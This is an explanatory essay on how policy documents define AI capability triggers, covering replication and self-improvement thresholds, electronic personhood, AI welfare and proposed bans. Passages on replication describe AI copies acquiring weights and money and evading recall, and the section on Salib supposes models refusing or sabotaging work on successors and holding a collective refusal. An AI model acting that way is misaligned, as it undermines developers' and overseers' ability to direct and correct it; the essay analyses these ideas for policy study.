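# How policy documents chose the AI capabilities that trigger new obligations

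## What a capability trigger is

For about twenty years, governments, companies and groups of researchers have been writing plans for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that did not yet exist. These plans often name something a future system might become able to do, such as copying itself or coaching a novice through making a weapon, and attach new obligations that apply once a system can do it. The condition that brings in the obligations is a trigger. When the condition is an ability of the AI system, policy writers usually call it a capability threshold, and some call it a tripwire. Other triggers include compute thresholds, which depend on how much calculation went into training a model.

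The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states a capability trigger as a conditional: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if they are not ready, the developer delays. Much of the appeal is political, because people who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same commitment. The second group thinks it is agreeing to little more than some testing.

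Writers on AI also use the term "red line", which overlaps with "trigger". The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a red line as a boundary that the parties agree nobody should cross. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and defined a red line to them as a limit that, once crossed, should prompt a big response from developers or governments, which is effectively a trigger. When a system crosses the line, a policy that prohibited crossing it has failed, while a policy that used it as a trigger now requires the planned response.

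### Replication, improvement and autonomy

Three abilities recur in these documents, and each of the words covers a wide range.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) adopts a literal definition of self-replication, in which an AI system creates a separate, running copy of itself with the same functions and without human help. A system could meet that definition by copying itself onto a spare machine provided by its testers. Autonomous replication requires much more. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests, divides it into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights (the learned numbers that define the model), running them on new computers, acquiring the money or computing power needed to do so, and continuing to run there without humans regaining control.

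Self-improvement means that an AI system raises its own abilities or those of its successors. It is "recursive" when each gain speeds up the next, an idea that Field and colleagues trace to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Recent company policies describe it more concretely as automated AI research, meaning AI that does the work of the people who build AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, quotes one Anthropic threshold as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company.

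Autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. According to METR's survey, Microsoft's policy defines one level of autonomy as the ability to complete general tasks that would take a person several days. Older legal texts use the word more loosely, sometimes for any machine that acts without an operator at the controls.

### The four parts of a trigger

A complete trigger names an ability, a test that shows the ability, an obligation that follows, and someone who bears the obligation. The Carnegie Endowment's worked example has all four. The ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal test would give determined novices a laboratory and the model and see how many succeeded. No one can responsibly run that test, so testers use harmless stand-in tasks or exam questions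 instead. The developer bears the obligation, which is to offer the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and to store it only if thieves would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

Many published triggers lack one or more of these parts. Take the condition "the system can copy itself", written first as a principle and then as a rule:

- *Principle:* No AI system should be able to copy itself unless a human approves.
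- *Rule:* If a model completes at least half of a fixed list of tasks, each at least once in ten tries, its developer stops training until the next level of protection against theft is in place.

The principle follows the IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety issued in Beijing in March 2024. It rules out any system able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, and this includes making new systems of similar or greater ability. The fear behind the principle is easy to understand, but nearly everything needed to use it as a trigger is undefined. An engineer who tells an AI agent to set up a second server has arguably approved the copy the agent then makes. It is also unclear whether "able" means having the skill or also having the opportunity, so the principle may or may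 not cover a system that knows how to copy itself but is secured well enough to prevent it. The principle also doesn't include a test, a consequence or a responsible party.

The rule condenses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first published policy of its kind from an AI company. Anthropic planned to test models on tasks that would take a human specialist two to eight hours, with a budget of roughly $1,000 per attempt. The tasks were simpler precursors of surviving and spreading in the real world. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, because Anthropic reasoned that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If a model passed half the tasks, the company had to put the next level's containment measures in place before training further, or pause if it had not built them yet. A designated officer was to report to the board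 each quarter on whether the company was keeping to the plan.

All four parts are there, so two testers with the same model and task list would mostly agree on the result. They could still differ by chance. A model with a true success rate of one in ten passes a ten-try task about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), but with fifty tries it would pass more than 99% of the time. The number of tries is therefore as much a policy decision as the choice of ability.

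The larger gap is between the tasks and the danger they are meant to detect. Anthropic called its five tasks placeholders that would almost certainly change, and it conceded that a model over the line would still be unlikely to persist in the outside world. The think tank IAPS objected in *Responsible Scaling* that the 50% boundary is hard to express as an amount of risk to society. The AI Security Institute, which breaks the ability into component tasks, argues that a model that fails them probably cannot replicate on its own, but does not claim that a model that passes them all can. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it, and I see no way to draft around this problem.

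### Four standards

Four questions help in judging any trigger: is it clear, can anyone observe it before harm occurs, is it causally linked to harm, and does it fire early enough to act on?

A trigger is clear if competent people who apply it to the same system reach the same answer. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, says that red lines should cover well-defined, measurable behaviour, and that some of its own candidates do not fully meet this standard. For example, "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define because whether advice is effective depends on what the user already knows.

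To observe a capability before it causes harm, testers need a test they can run safely. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes that each threshold come with a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a real weapon. Some thresholds can't be tested in advance this way. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, gives two signs of recursive self-improvement. One, which the policy labels a lagging indicator, is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which would be seen only after the self-improvement had happened.

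To tie a capability to harm, Karnofsky asks for a plausible account of how it could cause large-scale damage, meaning a real chance of more than $100 billion in losses or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. An alarming ability such as fraud can fall short of this threshold, because banks would probably spend more on detection after the first incidents and prevent much of the expected harm.

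A trigger also has to come early enough, because a developer can see an ability in the laboratory and still lack the safeguards for it. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and set the tests to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase short of the level it feared. But according to the same policy, the security needed one level higher would take several years of advance planning, and a margin measured in compute can run out much faster than that. A trigger can also come too early. One researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that a near-term threshold might be reached and turn out to be no big deal, with useful work held up for nothing.

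### The recombinant-DNA precedent

Molecular biologists faced much the same problem in the 1970s. Recombinant DNA techniques, which join DNA from different organisms, raised the worry that a laboratory might make and release a new pathogen. In 1974 a committee under the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in some of the work. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, call the resulting pause the first voluntary moratorium in the field's history. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to settle how the research could resume.

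*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each type of experiment.

| Containment | Main precautions | Example of an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from microbes that already exchange genes in nature |
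| Low | No mouth pipetting, access for laboratory staff only | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, negative air pressure, host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Putting animal-virus genes into bacteria |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste | Making the more virulent human pathogens resistant to useful drugs |
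| None adequate: defer | No facility yet good enough | Cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms |

The scheme has the four parts of a trigger, but with an activity in place of an ability. The source of the DNA served as the test, and the containment level was the obligation. The individual investigator had to meet that obligation and warn laboratory staff of the hazards before work began. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the principles into guidelines for the research it funded, which gave scientists a financial reason to comply.

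The biologists did well on clarity and timing, but they were guessing about the causal tie. Berg and colleagues acknowledged this, saying that they expected early risk estimates to be intuitive and that the assignments were interim and could be revised up or down. Critics have objected more to who set the levels than to the levels themselves. Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar model let technical experts decide which questions counted and left the public to accept the answers.

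Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its policy, on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use. The company pointed out a weakness in the comparison, which is that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher AI levels describe systems nobody has built. Another difference is that a biologist knows where the DNA comes from before starting, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do by training it, and by then the model is already on the company's servers.

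### Three kinds of document

AI triggers appear in three kinds of document. Foresight reports come from government planning units and expert panels, which write them to alert officials to possible futures; they bind no one. Ethics guidelines come from civil-society groups, professional bodies and advisory committees, and state how people ought to build and use AI. They are voluntary, and Blue and Hogan report the complaint that companies favour them as a way around regulation. Frontier safety policies come from the developers of the most advanced models, who use them to tie capability thresholds to safeguards. The main examples are these:

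**Foresight reports**

- 2006: *Utopian Dream or Rise of the Machines?*, for the UK government's Horizon Scanning Centre
- 2009: interim report of the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, from the AI researchers' society AAAI

**Ethics guidelines and statements of principle**

- 2017: Asilomar AI Principles, from a Future of Life Institute conference at the biologists' old venue
- 2018: Toronto Declaration, from Amnesty International and Access Now
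- 2018: Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI
- 2019: Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, from the European Union's High-Level Expert Group
- 2024: the Beijing statement on red lines, from IDAIS
- 2025: the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026

**Frontier safety policies**

- September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy
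- December 2023: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework
- May 2024: Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework
- By December 2025: policies from nine more companies, among them Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies. Most are still much less quantitative than the one-in-ten rule. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes current threshold definitions as largely qualitative.

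Capability triggers vary in legal force. Companies began publishing them voluntarily, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still labelled voluntary. Lawmakers have since built on the practice. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. Anthropic uses separate documents to address statutory requirements that differ from its own policy.

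## The view that advanced machines need a legal status of their own

Frontier safety policies put obligations on developers, whereas an older set of proposals would have changed the legal status of the machines themselves. Once robots could do certain things, the law would treat them as holders of rights, or at least as something a court could order to pay damages. The best-known official versions are a 2006 British foresight paper and a 2017 European Parliament resolution.

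### The 2006 scan

"Robo-rights: Utopian dream or rise of the machines?" was one of 270 papers that the British government commissioned to look for issues that might arise by 2056, according to The Register's *Thinktank kicks off robotic civil rights debate*. The consultancy Outsights and the polling company Ipsos MORI wrote it for the government's Horizon Scanning Centre. The paper explored possibilities, and Beard said in *Robots have rights too!*, an American radio report, that the two firms insisted it was not a prediction.

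Outsights and Ipsos MORI expected a "monumental shift" if robots became able to reproduce, improve themselves or gain artificial intelligence. InformationWeek's *Robots Will Get Same Rights As Humans* quotes their sentence on the consequence, which has slightly different conditions. If AI is achieved and widely deployed, or if robots "can reproduce and improve themselves", people may call for human rights to cover robots. This version requires self-improvement as well as reproduction, when either was enough in the first.

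Either way, the abilities would lead only to a demand for rights, and obligations would follow if a government agreed to it. A state that granted full rights would owe robots income support, housing and possibly "robo-healthcare" to repair them. Robots would vote, pay taxes and perhaps do compulsory military service. They might also sue a state that denied them rights, as Satter (2006) reported for the Associated Press.

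The paper covered all this in a little over 700 words, with a likelihood rating of one star out of three and a timescale of 21 to 50 years or more. It included no test for any of the three abilities. It is also unclear why they should entitle a machine to anything, since computer viruses were already copying themselves in 2006 and that did not entitle them to benefits such as housing. The term "artificial intelligence" was even less useful as a trigger, because researchers had applied it to working programs since the 1950s. Julian Thompson of Ipsos MORI gave Beard a more promising reason when he asked where to draw the line with citizenship if people create machines with "complex understanding of themselves and the world around them".

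The roboticist Alan Winfield wondered in *The Rights of Robot* (2007) whether he was reading a government report or a script from the cartoon *Futurama*. He complained that the report left unclear whether people or robots would be calling for the rights. He thought the chance of robots having human rights within 20 to 50 years was negligible, because robots then had roughly the intelligence of insects. In a talk reported in *Rights for robots?* (2007), he said researchers were decades or more from understanding the architecture of intelligence, and that this, rather than computing power, was the obstacle.

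Winfield had no objection in principle, and could imagine rights for sentient robots that discussed art, philosophy and mathematics with people and had hopes of their own. Language models now discuss these subjects with people, although Winfield had pictured that ability arriving together with sentience. They have no robot body, and there is no agreement that they are sentient.

A public debate in London in April 2007 took the scan as its starting point. Noel Sharkey, the robotics professor who chaired it, warned in *What will the next 50 years bring in robotics research?* (2007) that robots might have to make decisions affecting people's lives long before anyone could settle whether robots would be conscious. *Attack of the killer robots*, a blog post about the debate, reported that the experts were more worried about unthinking machines with little human oversight, especially military drones.

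That worry outlasted the earlier scan's triggers. *Robotics Horizon* (Penders, 2014), a later horizon scan for the Government Office for Science, used none of them. It doesn't mention robots that reproduce or improve themselves, or rights for robots, and it treats artificial intelligence as an ordinary component that helps a robot work outside a controlled factory cell. It still discusses autonomy, in the loose sense of working without direct human control, but the questions it raises are about people, such as who is liable when a driverless vehicle goes wrong and who may look at the images a care robot records. Most driverless systems still had a human supervisor because of the liability problem. Penders reported a consensus for using existing law where possible, since faster developments could soon make special laws for robots outdated.

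### The European Parliament's electronic persons

The European Parliament did want special rules. Its legal affairs committee set up a working group in 2015, which delivered a draft resolution on 31 May 2016 under the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux. In the final version, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members asked the European Commission to draw up a definition of smart autonomous robots from five characteristics. A smart robot:

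- gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and trades and analyses those data
- learns from experience and interaction (an optional criterion)
- has at least a minor physical support
- adapts its behaviour to its environment
- is not alive in the biological sense

The draft had only the first four criteria. The one about life first appears in the committee's January 2017 version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017). Because learning is optional, the criteria are easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner that senses the furniture, steers round it and sends a map to its owner's phone arguably meets them. A language model might not, depending on whether the server it runs on counts as a minor physical support.

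Most of the obligations fell on people. Members wanted an EU register for any categories of advanced robot that the Commission found to need one, and suggested a new European agency might run it. They asked the Commission to consider making producers or owners take out insurance, as car owners must, with a fund to compensate victims of uninsured robots. Each robot would have a registration number, so anyone dealing with it could look up its fund and the limits on that fund's liability. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund could have their liability limited in return.

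The proposal that drew the headlines would create a legal status for robots "in the long run", making at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members only asked the Commission to study this, and did not say how to tell which robots are the most sophisticated. They added that, for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

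The idea had already been scaled back. *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study the legal affairs committee commissioned from a French legal scholar, quotes the original draft at length, so readers can compare the two versions.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Adopted text, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Have "specific rights and obligations", including paying for damage | Pay for damage; no mention of rights |
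| A robot that learns more and acts more independently | Lowers other people's responsibility, though long "education" raises the teacher's | Raises its trainer's responsibility |
| New liability rules | Should settle how far a machine is itself responsible | May be needed to clarify the liability of the various actors |
| Asimov's fictional laws of robotics | Apply to designers, producers and operators until robots become self-aware, if they ever do | Apply to designers, producers and operators; no mention of self-awareness |

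The change on learning matters most because, under the draft, a company could have reduced its share of the blame by selling a less predictable robot. The adopted text removes that incentive, at least for whoever trains the robot.

Published counts of the vote on 16 February differ. The official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* in its Legislative Observatory, gives 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions. EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, and *Delvaux report adopted*, from the bioethics news site Genethique, gives 313 to 285 with 20. Because the totals differ (609, 604 and 618) and members had tabled many amendments, some of the counts may belong to other votes in the same sitting. The resolution passed by any of these counts,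 but it did not bind the Commission, which only had to give reasons if it refused.

### A victim with no one to sue

Electronic personality addressed a real legal difficulty. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, an injured person had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. A manufacturer, owner or user could also be liable under fault-based rules if they could have foreseen and avoided the harm.

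A delivery robot might learn, over months on the streets, to save time by cutting across a cycle path, and then knock down a cyclist. The manufacturer could argue that the robot had no defect when it left the factory, and the owner that nobody could have predicted what it would learn. If a court accepted both arguments, the injured cyclist would have nobody to hold liable. Members of the Parliament had this sort of case in mind when they wrote that the law could not cover robots that learn from "their own variable experience" and behave unforeseeably. They reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less sense it makes to treat it as someone's tool.

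A supporter of electronic personality can add that the law already treats companies as persons, though they have no minds. If a robot were registered and had money set aside for claims, the cyclist could sue it alone, without working out whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the owner was to blame.

A robot has no money unless people provide it, so the cyclist's compensation would come from the insurance or the fund, and a direct claim against the insurer or the fund would work just as well. Nevejans likewise told the committee that insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would serve victims far better than making the robot liable. Legal personality could even leave victims worse off if the people behind the robot had capped their own liability by paying into its fund.

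Her other arguments are less convincing. She argued that if a person stands behind the robot, its legal personality is a pointless fiction, and if nobody does, a machine without feelings or a will of its own becomes a legal actor. But people stand behind every company too, and company personality is still useful. She also predicted that farm robots would demand leave and care robots would demand a salary. That doesn't follow, because a company can own property and be sued without having a right to a salary or leave. She was responding to the draft, though, which gave electronic persons "specific rights" without saying which ones.

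Winfield returned to the subject ten years after the scan, in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017). He welcomed the proposed agency and code of ethics but called personhood "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", arguing that humans are the responsible agents and robots are artefacts. That was a founding idea of the Principles of Robotics, which he helped draft in 2010. In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott objects that such principles assume too easily that people know the limits of what robots will become. Prescott may be right about the long run, but a court deciding the cyclist's case has to judge the robot as it is now.

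In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. Nevejans was one of the organisers, and the letter partly repeats her earlier case. The signatories wrote that the proposal rested on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do and on a false belief that victims could never prove liability. They also went through the possible legal models. A robot modelled on a natural person would hold human rights, while one modelled on a company would still need people to represent it and one modelled on a trust would need a human trustee.

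On 20 October 2020, the Parliament dropped its 2017 idea of an "electronic person". In a resolution on civil liability for AI, members wrote that harm from AI systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and that giving the systems legal personality was unnecessary. They proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for operators of high-risk systems, and kept the 2017 idea of compulsory insurance to back it.

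The EU has since narrowed the original gap through product law. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into force by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective, and they can presume a defect where one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The delivery robot's manufacturer would find it much harder to argue that the machine was fine when it left the factory. The EU's AI Act also places its duties on the people and organisations that supply or use AI.

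### Consciousness and agency as triggers

Nevejans, a leading opponent of electronic personality, dismissed a robot as "devoid of consciousness, feelings, thoughts or its own will", but she accepted that if a machine became conscious, people would have to respect its basic rights. She found the prospect of a conscious machine so dangerous that she wanted strict regulation of any research that might produce one, along with external control of research on self-replicating robots.

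The surgeon Hutan Ashrafian (2014) noted that writers thought conscious, sentient and rational machines deserved rights, and argued that such rights could come only with matching responsibilities. This is hard to defend as a general rule, since a newborn baby has rights but no responsibilities.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and eight co-authors including the philosopher David Chalmers, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or "robustly agentic" in the near future. Either property might be enough for a system's interests to matter for its own sake. Robust agency means, roughly, setting and pursuing goals through something like beliefs, desires and intentions. This is more demanding than autonomy as company policies use the word, because a program could finish several days' work unsupervised without wanting anything.

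Long, Sebo and their colleagues ask AI companies to acknowledge that AI welfare is a serious and difficult issue, to assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and robust agency, and to prepare policies for treating them with an appropriate level of moral concern. These obligations are modest compared with those of 2006, and don't include giving robots votes or housing. Long, Sebo and their colleagues do not claim that any existing system is conscious, but they think a realistic chance of consciousness is enough to require preparation. In an earlier paper, Sebo and Long suggested that a chance of one in a thousand was large enough to count.

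Nobody can measure the chance of consciousness finely enough to use a figure like that as a threshold. Two careful assessors of the same model could give estimates that differ a hundredfold. The most systematic attempt at a test, by Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues in 2023, drew 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system has a central workspace that makes information available to all its parts. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. The indicators depend on theories that conflict, however, and some theories hold that no program on an ordinary computer could be conscious, whatever its design. Asking the model is even less reliable, because it has learned from a vast amount of human writing about what it is like to be conscious. Agency is easier to study because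 much of it shows in behaviour, but people disagree about whether agency without feeling creates any duties.

Anthropic has acted without a test. It hired Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the paper, and announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, and in November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but it acted because it could not rule out the possibility and the measures placed little burden on the company. Similarly, a developer may apply a safeguard before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

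Others want to keep the question of legal status from arising. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that developers should avoid building systems that seem conscious, partly because people would start campaigning for their rights. Outsights and Ipsos MORI foresaw a similar campaign, but Suleyman expects it to start once machines appear to have minds, even if they cannot reproduce. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

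Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in "Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development". This is a strong objection to electronic personality, because that status was meant to make the robot itself responsible for damage. It is a weaker objection to duties of care towards a system that might be able to suffer. The law requires a dog's owner to feed it and may also make the owner pay when it bites someone, without treating the dog as a person.

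## The view that self-replication and self-improvement need strict control or a ban

The 2006 scan treated reproduction and self-improvement as abilities that might one day entitle a robot to rights. Many AI researchers want strict controls or a ban before a machine has either ability, because they think the resulting process could grow too fast for anyone to stop. Simple arithmetic shows how this argument works and where it could fail.

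### Growth that outruns the response

Suppose an AI agent costs $1,000 a month to run on rented computers and earns $2,000 a month from online work. It spends the surplus on running a second copy, and every later copy does the same. The number of copies doubles each month, reaching 1,024 after ten months and just over a million after twenty, when the rent is about $1 billion a month.

Suppose investigators find and delete 99.9% of the copies. If they do it in month ten, one copy is left, but if they wait until month twenty, about 1,000 are left, and ten months later there are a million again.

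Growth in this example depends heavily on the margin between a copy's earnings and its rent. If a copy earns $1,100 a month, the population grows by 10% a month and takes just over seven months to double. If it earns $900, it can't cover its rent and the population dies out. Earnings would also fall as copies competed for the same work, and a computing bill in the billions would be hard to hide. But the argument only requires growth to continue until new copies appear faster than people can remove them.

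Self-improvement could get out of control in a different way. In 1965, I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

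Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on how long each generation takes to produce the next. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the fourth takes six weeks, and all later generations arrive within two years of the start. A regulator who needs three months to examine a model would keep up with the first three and then fall behind. If each generation instead takes 25% longer than the last, because the easy improvements came first, the fourth takes almost two years and there is no intelligence explosion. Improvement also needs chips and experiments, which take time however clever the designer is. But self-replication can speed up self-improvement, and the reverse, because a million copies of a competent AI researcher could all do research.

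Most regulators can wait for some harm to occur and then respond. A car maker can recall a model with faulty brakes, but a self-replicating AI could keep spreading during the response. Nobody has a procedure for recalling AI copies running on computers in many countries, and a system much more capable than its overseers might resist a recall. Controls would therefore have to exist before self-replication or self-improvement began. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show how strict the controls should be, and if either process were slow, it would leave time to test and correct.

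### Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

The usual argument assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Salib (2024) disputes this assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the system that built it for the same reasons that it threatens people.

Salib imagines an AI with the goal of making paper clips. It builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new system starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal might not help. If the goal counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the original has created a stronger rival for the same steel.

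Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of a more capable system, and ensuring that an improved version keeps its goals. A system with only the first two has good reason to refrain. Salib thinks the third will probably come last, since roughly human intelligence is enough to see the danger, while preserving goals in an improved system is hard even for people. He adds that AI systems may be better than people at sticking to a collective refusal. He predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time at about human level.

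That last condition matters because companies already set models to work on their successors, and a reluctant model would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. The argument also applies only to an AI with a lasting goal that it wants to protect. A model that just completes the tasks it receives may have no objection to being replaced. The argument is even less reassuring about self-replication, because an exact copy may compete with the original but is no more capable. Salib wants regulators to pay more attention to dangers that don't depend on self-improvement, such as hacking and biological weapons, and he doesn't present his argument as a case against regulation.

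### Principle 22

Principle 22 of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles turned the growth argument into a rule. AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" must be subject to "strict safety and control measures" if they do so "in a manner that could lead to rapidly increasing quality or quantity". The principle does not specify who must apply these measures. The full list of principles appears in ACR 96, a resolution introduced in California's legislature in 2023 and available on LegiScan.

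"Quality" applies to self-improvement and "quantity" to self-replication, and "rapidly" is there because slow growth leaves time to respond. But the principle includes no rate, so it is unclear whether a population that doubles every year is growing rapidly. "Strict" is also unclear, since it could mean a sealed laboratory or only a second person's approval. The principle also leaves open who must apply the measures and who checks them.

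The words "designed to" leave a larger gap. They suit a program whose programmer writes a routine for improving or copying it, but language models acquire many abilities that nobody planned. A model trained to write and run software may learn enough to install itself on another machine. Its developer could truthfully say it had designed a coding assistant, and Principle 22 would not apply. A company that builds an AI system to develop better AI would find the principle much harder to avoid.

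Principle 21 does cover unplanned abilities, because it calls for planning and mitigation in proportion to the expected impact of any risk from AI. But it has no trigger, so a developer who sees no risk doesn't have to do anything. Principles 21 and 22 were evidently meant seriously, since they are two of only three among the 23 that use "must" to state a requirement.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the conference, collected candidate principles from earlier reports and surveyed participants about them. Small groups then revised the wording, and only principles that at least 90% of participants supported made the final list. This method favours vague wording, because people who disagree about what "strict" requires can all support the same principle. California's legislature endorsed the list in a 2018 resolution, ACR 215, as guidance for AI development and public policy. Resolutions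 of this type express the legislature's opinion, and ACR 215 created no duty for any developer.

Blue and Hogan object to the invitation-only meeting itself, arguing that it helped the institute promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe should be a priority today, and strengthened industry's control over AI governance. They also point out that veterans of the 1975 DNA conference met again 25 years later and agreed, together with lawyers and philosophers, that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial money had given the scientists conflicts of interest.

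The complaint about who was invited is fair. The complaint about the agenda is only partly convincing, since just five of the 23 principles come under "Longer-Term Issues" and the rest deal with subjects such as privacy, judicial transparency and autonomous weapons. The institute has not reliably sided with industry either. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not. The growth argument doesn't depend on who attended. Who was invited matters more when deciding how much risk is acceptable, because molecular biologists and AI researchers have no special authority to decide that for everyone else.

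### From a principle to a red line

The Beijing statement of March 2024 dropped the words "designed to", so its red line on unapproved copying and improvement applies whatever the developer intended. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, also set red lines on seeking power, assisting weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. They asked governments to require registration of models and training runs above certain computing power or capability thresholds.

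The statement refers to what a system is "able" to do, but its condition about approval makes most sense for an act, since a manager can approve a particular copy on a particular server but not a skill that a model already has. On this reading, the trigger is an unapproved copy or upgrade, which investigators could establish from computer logs without measuring the model's capabilities. The drawback is that this trigger comes late, because the first unapproved copy is also the start of the growth that the red line was supposed to prevent.

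The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, with more than 200 prominent signatories. The call left governments to choose the lines, but its organisers offered examples, including the Beijing red line on unapproved replication and improvement.

The United States was unlikely to take the lead on an international agreement. In September 2026, President Trump again told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Members of Congress who supported a ban proposed to start with a domestic one.

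### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. In a summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar had set a lower bar of matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

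The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems. In some cases, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The part closest to Principle 22 is a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and counts six on the bill's list. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. Between them, Reason and Roll Call identify five:

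| Precursor trait | Why it might cover AI already in use |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | The sponsors themselves said in September that current models can automate research |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | The sponsors also said that current models can do this |
| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Even general chemistry tuition gives a beginner some help |
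| Deceiving humans | Poker programs have bluffed professional players for years |
| Modifying its own functions | Some AI agents write new software tools for themselves |

These five include self-improvement twice, as automated research and as a system's changes to itself, but they do not include self-replication. The bill also closes the gap in Principle 22 by covering a trait that a system displays whether or not anyone designed it.

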